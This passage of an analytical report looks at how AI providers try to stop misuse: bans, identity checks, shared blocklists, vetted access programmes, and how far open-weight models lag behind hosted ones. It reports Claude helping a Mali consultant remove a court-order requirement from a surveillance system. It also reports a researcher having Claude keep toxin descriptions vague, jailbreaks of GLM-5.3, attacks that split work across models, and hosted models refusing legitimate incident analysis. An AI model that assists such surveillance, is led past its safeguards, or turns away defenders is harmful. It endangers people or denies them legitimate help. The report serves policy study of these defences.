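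Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition members, so these files could put people in serious danger.

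After Anthropic's ban, the agency could no longer use Claude for the programming, but it had already installed the system on its own computers. The intelligence files come from a local model, which no provider can switch off.

An earlier ban might have left the system unfinished, unless the consultant had switched to another company's model. Some users could realistically have done so. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences was already running a model on an internal network and had connected it to the software. Losing Claude would make such a user's programming slower or poorer, but it would not end the project.

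Distillation is more like the Mali case than the dating apps. Anthropic can stop a company from collecting more answers, but it can't retrieve those the company has saved or remove what a model has learned from them.

Bans also don't seem to have deterred the companies that Anthropic named in February. Anthropic later attributed nearly seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot as it had in February, and in two weeks of July it counted about eighty times as many from DeepSeek as in its whole February disclosure. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the figures cover different periods. Still, the increase is hard to explain if bans made large-scale access unaffordable.

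A ban does create work for a reseller, which has to create a new account, find another payment card and move its customers. Anthropic doesn't say how much time or money this takes, and when the reseller uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays for the traffic. Bans probably do more harm to a small operator who relies on a few accounts. One subscriber in Kenya, for example, was using a single account to write batches of 50 political posts that looked like the views of ordinary citizens. Anthropic closed the account before the posts had reached any real audience.

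Investigations before and after a ban can also be useful. When Alibaba moved to its second group of accounts, Anthropic found that some of them also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It could then target the reseller's network rather than one company. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and close them together instead of banning them one by one.

A provider that closes accounts too early can lose this kind of information. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's first campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. But a provider that waits to learn more also keeps supplying answers to those accounts.

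Governments can punish a company in ways that a provider can't. Just Security published a proposal for the United States to respond to distillation in stages, using existing legal powers. Anthropic asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and restrict their access to advanced chips. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier government plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Such penalties also work only against an identifiable company with something to lose, so they would do little about an anonymous reseller.

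### Identity checks

If bans fail because new accounts are easy to get, providers can make accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

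Such checks would make it more expensive to run thousands of accounts, since each would need a convincing identity. They are weaker against stolen keys, because the keys' owners may have passed every check. The person behind the orthopoxvirus relay could have verified the account honestly and still passed on requests from a dozen strangers.

Criminals have ways around identity checks too. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude had also built a system that automatically got accounts through verification on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. In a separate scheme, the criminal sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. After the victims completed the genuine check, the criminal took over the verified session.

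The privacy objection to identity checks is that the provider would hold a person's identity document alongside a record of what that person asked. Many people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't want connected to their name, and a thief or a government could obtain both records. Checking only suspicious accounts exposes fewer people, but the signs of suspicion include hidden network addresses and anonymous email, which dissidents and journalists use for good reasons. A provider could reduce the risk by having a separate company confirm the person's identity without passing on the document, but that company would also need protecting.

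### Shared blocklists

A banned user can go to another provider that doesn't know about the ban. Companies could prevent this by sharing a list of accounts, payment details and network addresses linked to misuse. They already share some information informally. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic also shares technical details of distillation campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies.

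Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic says US antitrust rules, which restrict cooperation between competitors, make this sharing harder. In its June letter, the company asked Congress to make it easier.

Sharing information between companies could help against fallback routing, which depends on the second company not knowing what the first refused. If Anthropic told its competitors which servers the chikungunya platform used, they could watch for its biology requests. The competitors would still need safeguards that block those requests, and the platform could move to new servers or to an open-weight model.

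A shared blocklist could harm users by spreading one company's mistakes to the others. Even an accurate monitor may flag mostly innocent accounts, as the earlier example of a million accounts showed. A vaccine researcher whom one company wrongly flags can go to another today, but companies that share a blocklist might all exclude her without telling her why. The owner of a stolen key could also be listed for what the thief did.

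Companies could avoid much of this by sharing only details of resellers' infrastructure and by checking a match before banning anyone. Sharing the refused requests would help competitors more, but it would also give them the private conversations of people who may have done nothing wrong.

### Duties on cloud companies and other intermediaries

A model developer's checks are incomplete when another company sells the access. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reports that the US agencies' advisory lists cloud providers and third-party aggregators among the routes distillers use. Aggregators offer many companies' models through one service. The chikungunya platform's users kept their access through broadly similar partners, whose zero data retention left Anthropic with little to examine.

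A government or a developer could require these intermediaries to verify their business customers, find out whether those customers resell access, and cut off any that serve excluded users. A stricter rule would make them monitor requests or keep the text for a limited time. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require evidence of who the user is and retaining some data. Requiring evidence of identity leads towards vetted access for scientists, while requiring some data to be kept conflicts directly with zero data retention.

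That conflict is the main privacy objection. A hospital or law firm may choose zero data retention because it has promised its clients confidentiality. If the cloud company has to store and inspect the text, the hospital or firm can no longer keep that promise in the same way. Even a rule that covered only identities would create another set of records about who uses which model.

Intermediaries have already exposed personal information. Some of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude came from services that people in the United States and Europe commonly use to send requests to many different models. These conversations were in at least a dozen languages and contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people.

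A narrower duty would require an intermediary to know who its business customers are and to make them keep records of their own users' identities, to be disclosed only after a specific finding of serious misuse. Conversations could then stay private in ordinary cases. Under this duty, Anthropic could have asked its partners who was sending the platform's requests, though an operator willing to invent identities could have lied to the partners too.

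## Vetting users, and what restrictions cost legitimate ones

Identity checks can keep banned users out, and can also let a provider give some customers answers it would refuse a stranger. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes of this kind for cybersecurity and biology, where legitimate and malicious users often need the same help.

### Why a filter can't settle dual-use biology

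Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two researchers who used Claude to design toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier let nearly all of their work through. The first researcher built an atlas of peptides, small protein-like molecules, from the venom of several groups of animals, then built software to generate improved versions. The stated goal was to find new drugs such as painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas covered paralysing molecules as well as pain-relieving ones. The paralysing ones derive from toxins that many countries export-control because they could serve as incapacitating weapons.

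The second researcher redesigned various toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again mostly for stated medical purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization ranks among the greatest epidemic threats. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of these proteins vague.

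Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, so it worked as intended when it did not block these working scientists, who were designing new molecules. A stricter classifier would have blocked them, along with a great deal of medical work. For example, several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. Saxitoxin, which the CIA once stockpiled for assassinations, is an essential tool for studying nerves.

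Anthropic writes that in fields like these, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes. Under these programmes, the provider would look at a user's account and institution and keep some data for later review, while filters would still restrict the most dangerous content.

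Vetting might not have made these two cases easy either. Both projects belonged to state research programmes, so checking the researcher's institution could well have confirmed that the work was genuine. Anthropic's concern about the venom project came partly from international assessments of where it was taking place. A provider can use such assessments to turn away all of a country's scientists, but not to identify which ones are dangerous.

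The request for vague reports is also hard to interpret, because someone hiding a weapon would make it, but so might a laboratory protecting an unpublished discovery. Anthropic knew about the request only because it could read the conversation, which is a good reason to keep records even for users who have passed every check. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from an excluded region, so the bans didn't depend on whether the science was acceptable.

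### How the programmes work

The most developed programmes are in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in software for building websites. If an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits the flaw, the model refuses and offers a program that checks whether a system is vulnerable. A vetted user gets the exploit code, which is useful for testing whether a repair has worked, but GPT-5.5 still refuses if that user asks it to try the code on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released in May 2026 to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, writes a program for attacking the live site and, in OpenAI's example, checks it by breaking into a test system.

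OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The request doesn't show any of these versions who owns the target website, so OpenAI decides in advance which users it trusts to attack only systems they have permission to test, and monitors for misuse afterwards.

OpenAI now runs this programme under the name Daybreak, with two levels called Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. The higher levels cover penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

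| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of security work, such as an accreditation | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
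| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Penetration testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Review of identity and intended use | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and intended use | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
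| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Separate approval, verified security set-up | A newer specialised model |

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference and mass data destruction at every access level. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, so approved users have to turn them on. Other requests stay under ordinary safeguards.

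Both companies also want to be able to review what vetted users do. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default as 30 days, the same as for Fable. It also describes a similar exemption for some customers until they can store the records themselves. OpenAI treats vetting and zero data retention as separate approvals. A customer with both must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

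Anthropic's exemption is in tension with the company's conclusion that safe access in biology requires keeping some data. When a customer is exempt, the provider depends more on having admitted the right people.

In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted version of its services to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI weighs factors including their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of trouble for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted researchers apply to use Mythos 5.2.

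Anthropic has also tried to make its public filter less disruptive. Forkast reports that the company retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to recognise everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. This cut the number of harmless biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and drug design still went to the weaker model, so the change helped patients and students much more than it helped professional biologists.

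### What vetted defenders have found

The best evidence that selective access helps defenders comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

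Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the project's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This number is impressive, but it comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found rather than repaired. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Volunteers maintain many of the most widely used open-source programs, and they may not have time to deal with everything a model finds. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in August, when it set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure such programs.

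To judge how much the head start achieved, outsiders would need to know how many of these flaws the partners fixed before attackers could have found them with another model, and how many the partners would have found with their existing tools. OpenAI has said that early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber confirmed severe vulnerabilities and that it would publish the technical details later.

### The safety penalty

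Safeguards can hinder defenders outside these programmes. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, discovered that a system of AI agents had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To find out what the intruder had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions.

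Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with hosted models, but the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

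*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses this case to argue that safeguards now often favour attackers. By "safety penalty", David Bianco of Cisco Talos means the work that defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security tasks. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and there may be no time for that during an attack. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and either keep a substitute ready or use a model that never refuses.

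He is right that a refusal can hurt a defender badly, but he overstates the contrast. He writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's account mentions no delay and describes the analysis as unusually fast. Attackers also lose some time to refusals. Talos's study of attackers' files, published the same month, includes several people whose requests a model refused or repeatedly resisted.

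The intruder at Hugging Face was also very unusual. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own models carried out the attack during a test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it provides little evidence about how easily a criminal can avoid them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

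Some people drew stronger conclusions before OpenAI's part in the attack became public. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that people responding to an attack need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the problem he describes is real.

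The Trump administration was also partly responsible for the refusals. According to Platformer, it had made AI companies limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. Platformer also reports that frustration over the refusals led to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that Nvidia launched to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

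Trusted access could have solved much of Hugging Face's problem if the company had enrolled before the attack. By May, OpenAI's programme offered vetted users fewer refusals for malware analysis. Applying during the attack would probably have been too late. Even now, Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, said defenders need access to nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

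Hugging Face ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the attack data and the login credentials in it never left the company. Enrolling early wouldn't have provided this protection, because someone using a hosted model has to send that material to the provider. Under the default terms of Anthropic's programme, the provider then keeps it for a while.

### How vetting can fail

A vetted account is valuable to a thief because it can do things that an ordinary account can't. Anthropic therefore requires members of its programme to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access. This rule would have helped in one case from its September report, in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks.

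But a thief can do a lot in seven days. In another attack by the same criminal collective, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. OpenAI also requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key and restricts GPT-6 Cyber to network addresses on an approved list.

An insider already has a genuine login. For Red Team Access, Anthropic limits the number of users and asks the organisation to attest that it carries out background checks. This makes misuse by staff less likely, but Anthropic relies partly on the organisation's word. Retained records matter more here because they could let an investigator identify the employee who made a request. People close to a provider can also bypass vetting entirely, as the contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a flaw did.

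Some dangerous applicants would pass vetting without lying. One of the criminals in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and if his claim was true, he had the kind of record an honest applicant would show. Anthropic limits what he could do with approval by reserving exploit development and penetration testing for organisations.

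False affiliations should be easier to catch. A user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese arms manufacturer told Claude he represented an equipment maker in the US defence sector. An organisation applying for vetted access has to give its legal name, address and registration number, which a provider can check against public records.

The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. A fault like this can let in people who should have failed the checks, and correcting it takes access away from people who did nothing wrong.

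Users can also reach a restricted model through partner companies. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a plan to build the model into other companies' security products. Customers would receive a specific result, such as a fix for a flaw, but could not ask the model for an exploit.

Anthropic has so far withheld approval from outside products that let customers prompt the model directly. This is a sensible defence against a malicious customer, but it may not stop someone who breaks into the security company selling the product and reaches the model behind it. Criminals already attack suppliers to get at their customers. In one case in the September report, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the organisations it served.

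### Who is left out

Individuals can apply only for the lowest level of each company's cybersecurity programme. With Daybreak Blue, an independent researcher gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the more capable GPT-6 Astra. The researcher must have a paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. If OpenAI rejects the application, its support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

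Small firms can apply for access, but the requirements favour established companies. A penetration testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. The firm must employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and show evidence of recent work. It must also have been registered for at least a year, so a new company has to wait even if its testers are excellent.

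A criminal can register a company in a day, but these rules make that much less attractive by requiring a year's wait and two certificates. They also disadvantage honest newcomers, who have to compete with firms that already have the better model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes this point about the whole industry, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools.

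Reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than Anthropic's two-week target because of high demand. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can't join the programme until Anthropic finishes its new system for storing records.

People in excluded countries have the fewest options. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic's regional rules apply regardless of a scientist's reasons. A toxicologist in an excluded country who is researching new painkillers can use a weaker model or buy access from a reseller. Legitimate customers like this make it harder to spot the dangerous users who go through the same reseller.

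Both companies say they want to admit more people. OpenAI expects to widen access as its identity checks and monitoring improve, and says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Daybreak Blue users. While Anthropic reviews applicants for a higher level of access, it gives them a lower level if they qualify for it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic also argues that many defenders need a model's findings more than the model itself. Companies on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs without getting direct access to the model. This is a good way to help firms that mainly need to find and fix flaws. It would have done little for Hugging Face during the attack, because a tool that only suggests repairs can't reconstruct an intruder's movements from a log. An investigator doing that needs direct access approved in advance,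 or a model that runs on the company's own servers.

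## How far open-weight models can replace hosted ones

When hosted models refused to analyse the log of a break-in at Hugging Face, the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the analysis within hours. A criminal whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can also switch to an open-weight model. How much capability he loses depends largely on the lag between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag at three to seven months.

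### How researchers measure the lag

The most detailed estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

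AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst with little security knowledge might manage to others that require more than ten years' experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

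The second kind simulated an attack on a whole network. In one test, a model had to complete 32 steps to get through a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leading model for hacking.

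AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. But a long attack is closer to what a criminal wants to carry out, so seven months may be the more useful figure. The networks had no defenders watching them, so the results overstate how well every model would do against a well-protected company.

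Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured general ability instead, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long ago the best hosted model had scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months.

That figure depends on a generous rule, under which Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the hosted model is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Another index gives a shorter lag for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches GLM-5.2 with a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier.

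How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones also depends on the skill being measured. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a four-month-old hosted model at hacking, but to a six-month-old one overall.

It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell, but Epoch AI's rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of October 2026, six to seven months behind on that skill.

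Some of these estimates probably understate the gap between open-weight and hosted models. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. AISI may instead have overestimated the gap, since its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

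### How much stronger the newest hosted models are

The lag alone is a poor guide to how much capability a misuser loses today by switching to an open-weight model, because two models released four months apart may differ a little or a lot. In April 2026, the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

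*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model Moonshot released in July, was significantly weaker than the newest hosted models. The institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never got the browser to run code of the attacker's choosing, which is the most severe outcome. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat.

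Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because it considered the model so good at hacking. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of Chrome flaws. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to its first partners only in April.

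Anthropic competes with Zhipu and accuses it of copying Claude, so Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 need outside support. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the tests, offers some by citing a separate assessment by CAISI that also ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Even so, GLM-5.3 had caught up only with April's best model, not with the best available by then. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12 percent, while the leading hosted models of July succeeded in 20 of 41, or about 49 percent. If both tests counted success in the same way, the hosted models succeeded about four times as often. An attacker who needs a complete Chrome exploit would lose a lot by switching to GLM-5.3, at least until the next open-weight release.

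Epoch AI points out that the companies behind hosted models sometimes hold back their most capable ones for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which leaves those models out of these comparisons. The true gap may therefore be larger than the measured one, and it could widen without the measured gap changing if companies hold back more models. For misuse, though, the lag should be measured from when outsiders can first use a model, because they can't misuse it before then. Unreleased models matter more for defence, since a developer can use one to find flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

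Distillation of hosted models may be shortening the lag. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Zhipu didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. If it is true, stopping distillation would also give defenders more time, because open-weight developers would have to make more progress on their own.

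### What happens to safeguards once weights are public

People can misuse the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with little or no modification. It refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also found that it was only a few months behind leading hosted models in both fields. The hosted model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests on it.

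Other testers had similar results. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also made an altered version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most of its normal work. A misuser may not need to make such a version, because people share altered copies of open-weight models on sites such as Hugging Face.

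Before releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, Zhipu gave selected security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Early access gives defenders time to prepare, but access is no longer restricted once the weights are released.

Price is not much of a barrier either. One full attempt at a simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model also did much worse, so its low price partly reflects its weaker attack ability.

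These prices are for using a model on someone else's computers, where the operator could in principle monitor requests. Complete privacy requires running the model on one's own machine. The best open-weight models need expensive hardware, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best hosted models within a year. The lag for a lone misuser who uses his own machine may therefore be longer than the headline figures.

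### Using both kinds of model

A person can substitute an open-weight model for a hosted one and do the whole task with it, in which case the hosted provider sees nothing. A person can also combine the two, so that the open-weight model does the parts the hosted model would refuse and sends the rest to the hosted model.

Because open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, someone who wants to replace a hosted model with an open-weight one must wait for abilities that only the newest hosted models have. The lag gives much less protection against someone who combines the two, because they already use the newest hosted model for some of the work. The splitting attack that Brown and colleagues tested on GPT-5 combined models in this way.

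*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (September 2026) found that a stronger local model gained more from consulting a hosted one, even though one might expect hosted models to add less as open-weight models improve. A plausible reason is that a better local model writes better questions and makes better use of the answers.

If that result holds generally, hosted safeguards will remain relevant even when open-weight models are good, but they will be harder to enforce. A user with a strong local model can do the dangerous part of the work on their machine and send the hosted model only questions that look ordinary. Whether the provider detects the misuse then depends on monitoring across requests and linking accounts.

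Real misusers already combine models. The chikungunya platform used fallback routing, and the consultant in Mali used Claude to program a system that runs on a local model.

### How many attempts a lag affects

An invented example shows how the lag and the supply of substitutes work together. Suppose people make 100 attempts a month to misuse a new hosted model for something that no open-weight model can do yet, and open-weight models take six months to catch up. That makes 600 attempts. Suppose the provider's safeguards stop 70 percent of them, or 420. Half of those 420 people find an equally good substitute, for example another company's hosted model with weaker safeguards. The remaining 210 attempts lose the help:

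100 × 6 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 210

So the safeguards make a difference to 35 percent of the attempts. Of the other 390, the safeguards missed 180, and 210 went ahead with a substitute. The result changes with the lag and with the share of people who find a substitute:

| Share of stopped attempts that find an equal substitute | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Ten-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 224 | 336 | 560 |
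| 50% | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| 90% | 28 | 42 | 70 |

The share of refused people who find an equal substitute matters more here than how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. Researchers have measured the lag repeatedly, but there seems to be no good estimate of the share. Increasing the lag from four months, the bottom of AISI's latest range, to ten months, the top of its range for 2025, multiplies the number of affected attempts by two and a half. Reducing the share who find a substitute from 90 percent to 20 percent multiplies it by eight.

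That share also depends on what other companies do. During the lag, no open-weight model is good enough, so the only equal substitute is another hosted model. If every company with a comparable model protected it well, the share would be low, but if one left its model as easy to break as FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 to be, the share could be close to 90 percent for people who know where to look.

People who lose a hosted model's help may try again without it. If 140 of the 210 people try again in the seventh month with an open-weight model, the safeguards have prevented 70 attempts and delayed 140. A delayed attempt may still fail, because the flaw it relied on may be gone by then. Some of the 210 may instead go ahead at once with a weaker model and do less damage.

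The example also applies only to tasks that need the newest model, and many don't. A model from last year can write a convincing phishing email, so the lag for that task is zero, and a refusal affects no attempts by people willing to use an open-weight model.

### What defenders can do with the time

Software companies can fix many security bugs in a few months. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's engineers deserve some of the credit, because they had also become much better at directing the models and filtering out false reports, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

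Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after releasing the fix, largely because some users are slow to update. So a lag of four months may be only just long enough for a browser, and it is too short for a hospital whose machines run old software that nobody has permission to switch off. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly observes that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

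The time gained also helps mainly with old flaws. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. This is possible because anyone can read a fix in Firefox's public code as soon as Mozilla adds it. The attacks worked on six releases of the browser, needed only one click from the victim, and cost about $1,000 each.

Safeguards on Claude can no longer close this gap, because GLM-5.3 will always be available. Companies like Mozilla will have to get fixes to users faster. The hosted models' head start could also have given these companies time to prepare for this, but only if they expected it.

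Attackers also need less skill than they used to. Anthropic gave a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This kind of work used to take a specialist. The people involved worked for an AI company, though, so a novice might have needed much longer.

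Biological defences take much longer to build. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but Britain, the first country to approve a thoroughly tested one, did so in December 2020, almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published. A six-month lag would have ended before that approval. Producing enough doses for most of the world took even longer. Scientists in 2020 also knew which virus they were fighting, which people preparing for an engineered pathogen may not know.

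Delay is still valuable in biology, but there the benefit is that dangerous people have the capability for less time. Suppose that once the capability is freely available, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year. Keeping it out of reach for six more months avoids about half a percentage point of risk, which is worth a lot of effort when the disaster could kill millions of people. But the risk in later years stays the same unless people use the six months to improve the defences.

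These delays also do not add up over successive models. If safeguards hold back every new ability by six months, attackers stay six months behind where they would have been, however many models are released. Work on defences that take years to build therefore has to start before the dangerous model exists.

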